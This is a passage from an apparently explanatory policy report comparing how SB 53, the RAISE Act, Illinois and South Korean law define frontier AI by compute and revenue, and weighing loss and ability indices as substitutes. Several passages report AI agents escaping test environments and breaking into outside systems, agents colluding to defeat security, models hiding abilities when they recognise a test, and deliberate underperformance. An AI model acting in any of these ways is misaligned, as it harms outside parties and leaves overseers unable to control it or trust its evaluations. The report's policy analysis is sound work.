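SB 53 therefore defines "frontier" more narrowly than the study behind it. Bommasani and colleagues' examples of frontier models in March 2025 include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need about 520 trillion training tokens to exceed 10^26 FLOP, more than 14 times the 36 trillion used to train the most heavily trained small model in the European Commission's sample. SB 53 almost certainly excludes QwQ-32B for this reason.

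### Which duties depend on which test

The compute threshold brings a developer under the law, and the revenue threshold determines how much the law demands.

| Rule | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its languages and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
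| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

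The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, notes that most of the requirements apply only to developers over both thresholds. The civil penalty in SB 53 also depends on the revenue test (last row of the table). A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

### A vague standard inside a sharp boundary

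Many of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
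- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Some risks do not count, including those from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are less precise than they look because they describe an event that has not happened. A developer has to judge whether its model makes such an event foreseeable, and SB 53 does not specify how likely the event must be before the risk is "material". The terms "expert-level" and "meaningful" are also open-textured, like "vehicle" in Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park.

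This vagueness does less harm than it would in a test of scope. A firm that has never trained a model near 10^26 FLOP doesn't need to work out what "catastrophic risk" means, because SB 53 doesn't apply to it. The few firms that must work it out mostly have lawyers and safety teams. The law also protects a developer that makes a false statement about the risk in good faith, if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

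Large frontier developers must then make the standard more precise themselves. Their safety frameworks have to describe how they define and assess the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company can face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, so the commitments it writes can become binding. This gives the company clear notice of what the law requires, but also a reason to draft cautiously, since fewer commitments are easier to comply with. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these documents.

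### New York and Illinois follow

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The act defined a "large developer" as one that had trained such a model and spent over $100 million in total on computing.

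Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the test based on a developer's spending on computing with California's test based on revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this change as narrowing the group with the heaviest duties. For example, a laboratory that raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million of it on computing and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the December text, but would not be a large frontier developer under the amended one.

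Illinois adopted the same thresholds as California and New York. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that it goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those in California and New York.

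The table compares SB 53, the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and the Illinois law. The last three Illinois entries follow the text that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
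| Compute | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Money | More than $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | Same | Same |
| Modified models | Later training counts | Same | Same |
| Distilled models | No special rule | No special rule; the amendment removed it | No special rule |
| Who may change the definitions | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2027 | Legislature; a state office may recommend changes from 2028 | Legislature; a state agency may recommend changes from 2029 |

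New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, and each state must publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders will then be able to see which companies accept that the law covers them, and to ask about any that are missing. The EU has so far failed to provide such a list.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with such laws in October 2026. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Because the states' definitions match, companies don't have to work out their status three times. But if the 10^26 threshold is wrong, all three legislatures will have to correct it.

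### Cases B and D under the state laws

Case B, the chat model that a firm with $50 million in revenue trained with 4×10^25 FLOP, is below both thresholds, so none of the three laws covers it. If the firm had used three times the compute, it would be a frontier developer and would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit.

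The law also does not cover Case D, the best general model of its day. Its developer has $20 billion in revenue, forty times the revenue threshold, but the model used only 8×10^25 FLOP, below the compute threshold. The revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, so adding it could exempt small firms but could not cover a capable model that the compute threshold missed.

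The result for Case D could change after training. If the developer then used slightly more than 2×10^25 FLOP to improve the model's reasoning, the total would exceed 10^26 and every duty in the table for SB 53 would apply.

The company's other models could also matter. If the developer keeps a second model, trained with 1.5×10^26 FLOP, for internal use, it is a large frontier developer. Its framework and transparency reports still need to cover only its frontier models, and D is not one. SB 53's protection for employees is broader, because that part of the law defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. A member of the company's safety staff could therefore report a serious danger from D with legal protection, even though the company does not have to publish a risk assessment for it.

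### Does adapting a model make a company a frontier developer?

Many companies start from an *open-weight model*, a model whose developer has published its parameters so that others can download and modify it. Curl (2025) asks whether such a company must count the compute that the original developer used to train the model (*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, published on the legal website Lawfare).

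A hypothetical travel company with $10 billion in revenue takes an open-weight model trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP and uses another 10^22 FLOP to train it for customer service. A hypothetical AI company with $1 billion in revenue takes a model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP and uses another 3×10^25 FLOP to make it better at programming.

| Company | Cumulative reading: both developers' compute counts | Non-cumulative reading: only the adapter's compute counts |
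|---|---|---|
| Travel company | About 1.2×10^26: large frontier developer | 10^22: not covered |
| AI company | 1.1×10^26: large frontier developer | 3×10^25: not covered |

The cumulative reading covers too many companies. Under it, the travel company must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk even though it has added almost nothing to the model's abilities. Curl makes the same point about Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. He adds that Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used for Qwen, so a company adapting it may be unable to tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

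The non-cumulative reading covers too few developers. The AI company has produced a model built with more than 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither it nor the original developer counts as a frontier developer because of that model. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor, which sells a programming tool, could offer capabilities at or near the frontier with little oversight.

Curl thinks the wording of SB 53 seems to favour the cumulative reading, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. This is convincing for the definition of a frontier *model*, which expressly includes the original training run. But the definition of a frontier *developer* adds the condition that the person "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of compute to train the model. On the most natural reading, the travel company has a frontier model but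 is not a frontier developer, because it used only 10^22 FLOP itself. California's attorney general could reply that this condition refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training.

New York has the same condition. The text that the Illinois Senate passed refers only to training a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without mentioning the computing power that the person has used. That makes the cumulative reading easier to defend in Illinois, so laws with identical thresholds could treat the travel company differently.

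Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He admits that this is also ambiguous, since officials would have to decide what counts as substantial. The EU's indicator for modified models is easier to apply. It would make Airbnb responsible only if it used more than a third of the original compute, or 4×10^25 FLOP.

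Distillation creates a related gap. Curl warns that a developer could escape SB 53 by training a large model and distilling it into a smaller one below the threshold, and he suggests counting the large model's compute as well. The developer would escape only part of the law, because training the large model would make it a frontier developer even if it never released that model. A large company's framework would also have to address the risks of using the large model internally. But the company could sell the smaller model, which the public would be using, without a transparency report.

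### Regulating the developer instead of the model

There is a good case for basing the whole definition on facts about the company, such as its revenue, because much of what SB 53 requires concerns a company's conduct. A company has to protect its models from theft, manage the risks of internal use, respond to incidents and give staff a way to raise concerns. It needs these practices whichever model it is training, and it may need them most for a model it never releases.

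A developer-based test is also more stable. A company that finds a more efficient training method may take its next model below a compute threshold, but its revenue stays the same. Officials do not have to decide whether a modified model is a new one. They can often check revenue against audited accounts, but they mostly have to trust developers' compute figures.

A revenue test alone would also cover supermarkets and airlines, so a developer-based law still needs a way to identify AI companies. SB 53 identifies them by the compute used to train their models, which brings back the weakness that a developer-based test could avoid, as Case D shows. A law could instead set a minimum for spending on AI research or computing. The first version of New York's law had such a minimum, but it applied only to companies that had also trained a frontier model.

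The main objection is that a small firm can have a dangerous model. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may be needed "at that time".

A company with no customers could soon train a model with 10^26 FLOP, because investors could provide the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate this would cost. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed every 8 months, reaching the same ability three years later would cost only about $3 million, even at unchanged chip prices. A spending test could cover the well-funded start-up, but a threshold low enough to cover the later $3 million model would also cover many ordinary software companies.

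This objection is a stronger argument against exempting small developers from every duty than against giving them lighter duties. A start-up can report a serious accident to the state even if it lacks the staff to produce quarterly risk assessments. SB 53 imposes lighter duties on small developers above 10^26 FLOP, who must report incidents. Below that threshold, it only encourages reporting.

### South Korea combines uses, compute and size

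South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates both ordinary uses of AI and the largest systems. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the text of the Act's definitions. "High-impact AI" must meet two conditions. It must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and its use must fall in a listed area. The ten named areas are:

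- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities;
- health care and medical devices;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests;
- decisions with a significant impact on a person's rights, such as those on jobs and loans;
- transport;
- public bodies' decisions that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service;
- the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school.

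An eleventh entry in South Korea's list lets the government add other areas by presidential decree. The European Commission can add uses only within the EU's eight areas. South Korea can therefore respond faster to an unforeseen use, but companies there can be less sure that the list will stay the same.

Case A, the model that ranks job applicants, would probably be high-impact. Its operator would have to explain the results, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). An operator that is unsure of the classification can request official confirmation, a process that can draw on a committee of experts (Baker Botts, *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*).

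The compute threshold is in the Enforcement Decree, which the government issues under the Act. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives the draft's figure as at least 10^26 operations in total, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, gives 10^26 for the decree in force. The duty to assess and reduce risks applies to a system over the threshold only if the system also meets other criteria, such as using state-of-the-art technology and potentially having a broad impact on fundamental rights. Case D is therefore outside this rule too.

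Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model in the world met the Korean standard, although Epoch AI had counted two public models above 10^26 FLOP that April. Both statements rest on estimates, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use. Korean guidelines now offer several ways to calculate it, including theoretical calculations and hardware logs.

Company size matters for a separate duty. A foreign AI company without an office in South Korea may have to appoint a local representative if it reaches any of three thresholds:

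- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of a million Korean users a day over three months.

The user threshold could reach a company that is popular but earns very little, which the American revenue test would not do.

The responsible ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except where AI causes serious social harm. The detailed rules are still unsettled. On 24 August 2026, the software industry group BSA commented on a draft notice about how to meet the safety duties and asked the ministry to wait until work on revising the Act was complete (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안*, 2026).

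### Who may move the line

South Korea's government can change its compute threshold by amending a decree, which it can do quickly. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that the government approved a revised decree on 14 July 2026, less than six months after the first took effect. The reported changes concerned matters such as public procurement, not the compute threshold.

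California chose a slower method. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. It must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and public bodies. It must also judge each definition by three qualities:

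- *Advance knowability.* A company should be able to tell before training or releasing a model whether the law will cover it.
- *Simplicity.* Working out whether the law applies should be as easy as possible.
- *Outside verifiability.* People other than the developer should be able to check the answer.

The first quality, now part of a statute, resembles the addition to Schuett's tests that Maas reported. Compute does well on the first two qualities but less well on the third, because outsiders usually lack the figures. Revenue does well on all three if a company publishes its accounts. A test of dangerous abilities is closer to the law's purpose, but developers learn the result only after training.

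These qualities favour keeping the present tests. But the department must also ensure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development. If the best models come to need less compute, the most accurate definition may be harder for companies to apply in advance. The statute does not rank the two aims.

The California Department of Technology took public comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass into law, though Curl writes that the department can update the definition of a frontier model itself. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but legislators removed that power to satisfy the bill's opponents.

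In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) sees this rigidity as a growing problem. California and New York, unlike the European Commission, cannot designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. He also cites a projection that 239 models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. He wants Congress to create a national standard that takes capabilities into account and that officials can adjust.

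Federal law would make such a standard difficult to update, partly because rulemaking is slow. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer them and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. The White House also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 for a rule on selling AI chips to China.

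The courts are a less predictable obstacle. Until the *Loper Bright* ruling of 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule called *Chevron* deference. The Institute gives the example of a dispute over electric motors. Congress had set efficiency rules for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition. Today a court would be more likely to choose the reading it found better.

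The word "frontier" could lead to the same dispute. An early version of SB 1047 covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If Congress used that wording, someone would have to decide how much compute it meant in 2028. If Congress had not expressly given an agency this task, a developer could challenge the agency's figure in court.

Congress can reduce this risk by stating the power clearly, but the Institute sees dangers in both narrow and broad wording. An agency that could change only a compute figure might be unable to respond if a new method made compute a poor guide. Broad wording could conflict with the *major questions doctrine*, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. If an agency used compute for ten years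 and then switched to a capability test, a court might find that Congress had never clearly approved so large a change.

A third doctrine prevents Congress from giving away its power to legislate. It is currently weak, because Congress need only give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. Some judges want a stricter version, which might require Congress to give meaningful guidance on what makes a model "frontier".

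The Institute also describes a definition that could cover different models over time without a new threshold. US chemicals law has special rules for any substance not on an official list of those already manufactured. A law on AI could likewise define frontier models as those whose abilities regulators do not yet understand. A model would then leave the category once regulators understood it, even if no competitor had overtaken it. However, officials would need either a proxy for unfamiliarity or the power to classify each model.

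These federal doctrines limit what Congress can give to federal agencies, so they do not explain California's choice. A legislature that wants a flexible definition could let an agency replace the measure as well as the number, as Bommasani and colleagues' advice implies, and state the purpose any replacement must serve. Companies would then be somewhat less certain about next year's rules, and unelected officials would gain considerable power over which developers the law binds.

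## 2026: capable models below the line, and the return to capability tests

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of them were among the most capable models anyone had released. McCandlish was one of the OpenAI researchers behind the 2020 scaling study that helped persuade lawmakers to use compute as a proxy. Until the disclosure, the worry that a leading model could fall below the American threshold had rested on outsiders' estimates and invented examples such as Case D.

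McCandlish did not name the models or explain how Anthropic had counted their compute. The counting method could determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6×10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2×10^25 to generate training data with another model. Including the compute for data generation raises the total from 9×10^25 to 1.1×10^26. The European Commission's guidelines include it, while California's SB 53 mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications but not data generation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the disclosure which Claude models fall under SB 53.

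California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use 10^26 in their rules for the largest models. McCandlish's word "most" suggests that Anthropic also has models above that figure, in which case it must still publish a safety framework in California. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each model separately, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a leading model below the threshold. A competitor that kept all its models below 10^26 would have no duties under the three state laws, however capable those models were.

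Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, a tenfold cut from 10^26. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would have taken 10^25 by early 2026. To keep covering that ability, a legislature would already need a threshold lower than Anthropic's.

A lower threshold also covers more models, about three times as many by the end of 2026 in Kumar and Manning's central forecast. The number of extra companies the proposal would bind depends on what counts as a large developer.

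### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised the 10^25 figure on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said leading models are associated with roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more, so the rule would burden small firms and independent developers with much less capable systems. Well-funded laboratories, including Anthropic, could absorb the costs more easily, so the rule might protect them from smaller rivals.

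McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the first part of this argument, because some leading models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. The second part depends on the size test. At Heim and Koessler's price, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, an amount a small company can raise. Sacks therefore has a fair point against a threshold that applies to everyone, but his point is much weaker if companies below a high level of revenue or spending are exempt.

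In *RTFB*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) answers a similar accusation about two California bills from December 2026, AB 1 and SB 27, both of which he supports. He argues that their meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be worse off. His reply is convincing for the strictest duties, but a fixed cost would still burden the poorest covered company most. In any case, Anthropic's motives do not affect how much compute its models took, and a company that wanted lighter regulation would have had a reason not to disclose the figure.

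### California reviews its law

SB 53's reporting rule, like its compute threshold, proved too narrow in 2026. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that after OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into another company's systems, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported only if it involves a frontier model and causes death or bodily injury. Lowering the compute threshold would relax only the first condition, so a break-in that injures nobody would still not count as a loss of control under the law.

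OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and to AI agents that defeated companies' security measures, sometimes by working together.

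The review produced a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state published on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The governor's office summarised its recommendations under three heads:

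- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

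None of the three recommendations replaces the 10^26 compute threshold, but two of them change what a definition is needed for. If baseline standards apply to "all AI companies", the threshold matters less, and the state must instead decide which companies count as AI companies, including whether a supermarket that trains its own model to forecast demand counts.

The cap on recursive self-improvement is based on an ability, like Karnofsky's PASTA, and has the same weakness. If one employee had to approve each new design, the cap would not cover the system under a literal reading of "without human input", even if the employee approved everything.

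*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. It counts the decision about which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Setting the threshold too high is especially damaging to a law with this purpose, because developers whose leading models fall below it do not have to supply the evidence that might show lawmakers why it should be lower.

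### Pretraining loss

One substitute for compute is perplexity, a measure of how well the trained model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers should adopt it as a common measure of progress and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity is another way to express the loss that researchers already track. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, its loss at that point is −ln(*p*). Averaging over the whole text gives the model's loss, and:

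perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

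Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits he does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

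The proposal is for an industry standard, but a legislature could use the same measure. An important advantage of loss over compute is that it reflects better pretraining methods. If a developer finds a method that needs half the operations, its compute count falls but its loss does not get worse. A commenter from the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers loss to compute for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure. Loss is also fairly easy to predict. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, so a developer could estimate before a large run whether the result would cross a limit.

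### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, replied to McCandlish's disclosure the same day. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) highlights the contrast between GPT-4o and o3. The scores come from an index of overall ability that Anthropic uses internally.

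| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was 12 points more capable. Compute thresholds have the same weakness, as the earlier comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini showed. Loss may be a worse measure than compute here, because the EU and California at least include reinforcement learning in their compute counts.

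Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measured loss. They could change their training methods in ways that raise it without weakening the finished model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. Companies usually want a low loss to impress customers, but a company trying to avoid a legal duty would want a high one. If it also chose the test text, it could pick code that is unusually hard to predict.

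The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning *environments*, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. As Lorica notes, Anthropic also warns that companies could use a pause in pretraining to look for better training methods.

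Kaplan would keep the measure but track it alongside three others: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company whose model had a high loss could then still reach a limit on another measure. A legislature that copied this approach would have to decide whether crossing one limit was enough or a model had to cross several.

### Comparing loss between companies

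Each laboratory measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks the published scales can't be compared. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's leaders names an outside verifier, while Kaplan discusses evaluators who would work inside the laboratories.

Using the same text would not be enough, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 119. If the first divides the passage into 140 tokens and the second into 170, their losses per token are 0.85 and 0.70, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's window.

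Regulators could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would also need a test text that no developer had seen, and would have to run the test themselves or observe it. This seems feasible, but a legal limit on loss would require much more official involvement than a compute threshold.

Even with a perfectly comparable figure, the ability it represents would change over time. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that, among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the ability of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar for perplexity on code, web text and other training data.

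If the best models gained 15 index points a year, models at the same loss would therefore gain about 8, with a range of 5 to 11. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to the leading closed models. He is not sure that it does, especially if a cap left reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. A limit on loss written into law would still go out of date, though probably more slowly than models' abilities advance.

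### A composite index of ability

Kaplan's comparison relies on the second substitute, a single score that combines many tests of finished models. The best-known public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. It builds on the method that Ho and colleagues used to put GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale. Each model has an ability *C*. Each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which determines how sharply scores rise as ability increases. The expected score on a test is:

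score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, one with 160 would score 73%, and one with 170 would score 88%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. This makes two models' abilities comparable even if they took mostly different tests, as long as enough tests overlap.

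A law based on this index would cover o3 and other models that owe their ability to reinforcement learning. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) gives an example of a duty tied to a score, under which companies would have to devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models reached 205 points. When the post appeared on 19 November, Epoch AI rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169.

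The missing 36 points are hard to interpret. ptd cites a rule of thumb that 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete. At that rate, 36 points would mean tasks about 150 times as long. ptd also assumes that each doubling makes a model twice as dangerous, but calls that assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. The index measures success on tests, and the calculation doesn't connect any particular score to a particular harm.

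The scores are also inexact. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, regulators could not be confident which side the model was on. A statute could use the central estimate, but that estimate can change when Epoch AI adds new tests or models, because it calculates all the values together. A model could then cross the threshold even though its developer hadn't changed it. To prevent this, a legislature would have to freeze one version of the index, and eventually every leading model would pass that version's tests easily.

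The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of Epoch AI's data as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. If a threshold seemed several years away at the older rate, models could now reach it in about half the time.

Testers can raise a model's index score by giving it more time to reason, better tools or several attempts at each question, so a regulator would have to set limits on these for each question. It would also have to guard against deliberate underperformance, which a scored test of AGI would encourage too.

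Some models can also recognise when they are probably being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Such a model might hide an ability or behave more cautiously than in ordinary use. Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to increase further as models approach his 0.68–0.70 window, and the main methods of checking their behaviour to become less reliable. A high score would still show that a model has an ability, but a low score would be weaker evidence that it lacks one. A duty that began only at a high score would therefore miss some of the models that regulators most want to examine.

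Loss on ordinary text is probably harder for a model to distort than a test score, because it averages a very large number of small predictions made before the later stages of training. This makes it a useful check on test results. An unusually low loss alongside a mediocre test score would give examiners a reason to look again.

### Definitions relative to the leading models

A third substitute compares models with one another instead of using a fixed number. One wording would cover models no more than a year behind the best. Another would cover models better than any that has been deployed for at least 12 months. Both are easier to apply than the EU's test of whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models, because a year's margin leaves fewer close cases among the top models.

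The second wording also lets a company know in advance what standard its model has to exceed, even though it does not yet know how good that model will be. Suppose the company plans to release a model in eight months. The models it must compare itself with will have been available for a year by then, so they are all on the market today and the company can test them now.

Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025. If it was the best model available that day and the law used the ECI, the standard a year later would have been a score of about 154. GPT-6 Astra, at 169, would clearly exceed it. A new model at 156 would be a close case, because 156 is within Gemini 3 Pro's range. A relative definition therefore still needs a measure of ability and has all the difficulties of the index.

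The two wordings give different results when companies keep their strongest models for internal use. If "the best" includes unreleased models, a laboratory's secret progress could move a smaller competitor's model outside the law's scope without the competitor knowing. If only deployed models count, the standard doesn't rise until someone releases a better model, so more new models exceed it.

Both wordings share the Bletchley definition's flaw, that a dangerous model can leave the category when its rivals improve. The 12-month version has a better justification for this, because after a model has been available for a year, people have had time to discover its dangers and prepare for them. That reasoning works for a cyberattack that software companies can learn to block, but less well for a biological weapon, because a year may not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

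| Measure | Who could measure it | When the answer is known | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The developer, or an official with a secret test text | Roughly before training; exactly after pretraining | Choose a harder text, longer tokens or methods that worsen loss; improve the model later |
| Ability index | The developer or outside testers | After training and testing | Supply a weaker version; train the model to fail; limit its reasoning time |
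| Relative to the leaders | Whoever compares the models | The standard can be known beforehand; the result only after testing | Any method that lowers a test score; delay release until older models catch up |

### Proposals in Washington and Sacramento

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in Congress and the Great American AI Act is still a draft, so neither imposes duties on anyone. The White House relies on a voluntary review framework. A loose definition does little harm there, as in the law on the Pentagon's steering committee, but the framework also does little good if the company with the most worrying model declines to take part. The California governor's office presents its recommendations as an alternative to the voluntary approach in Washington.

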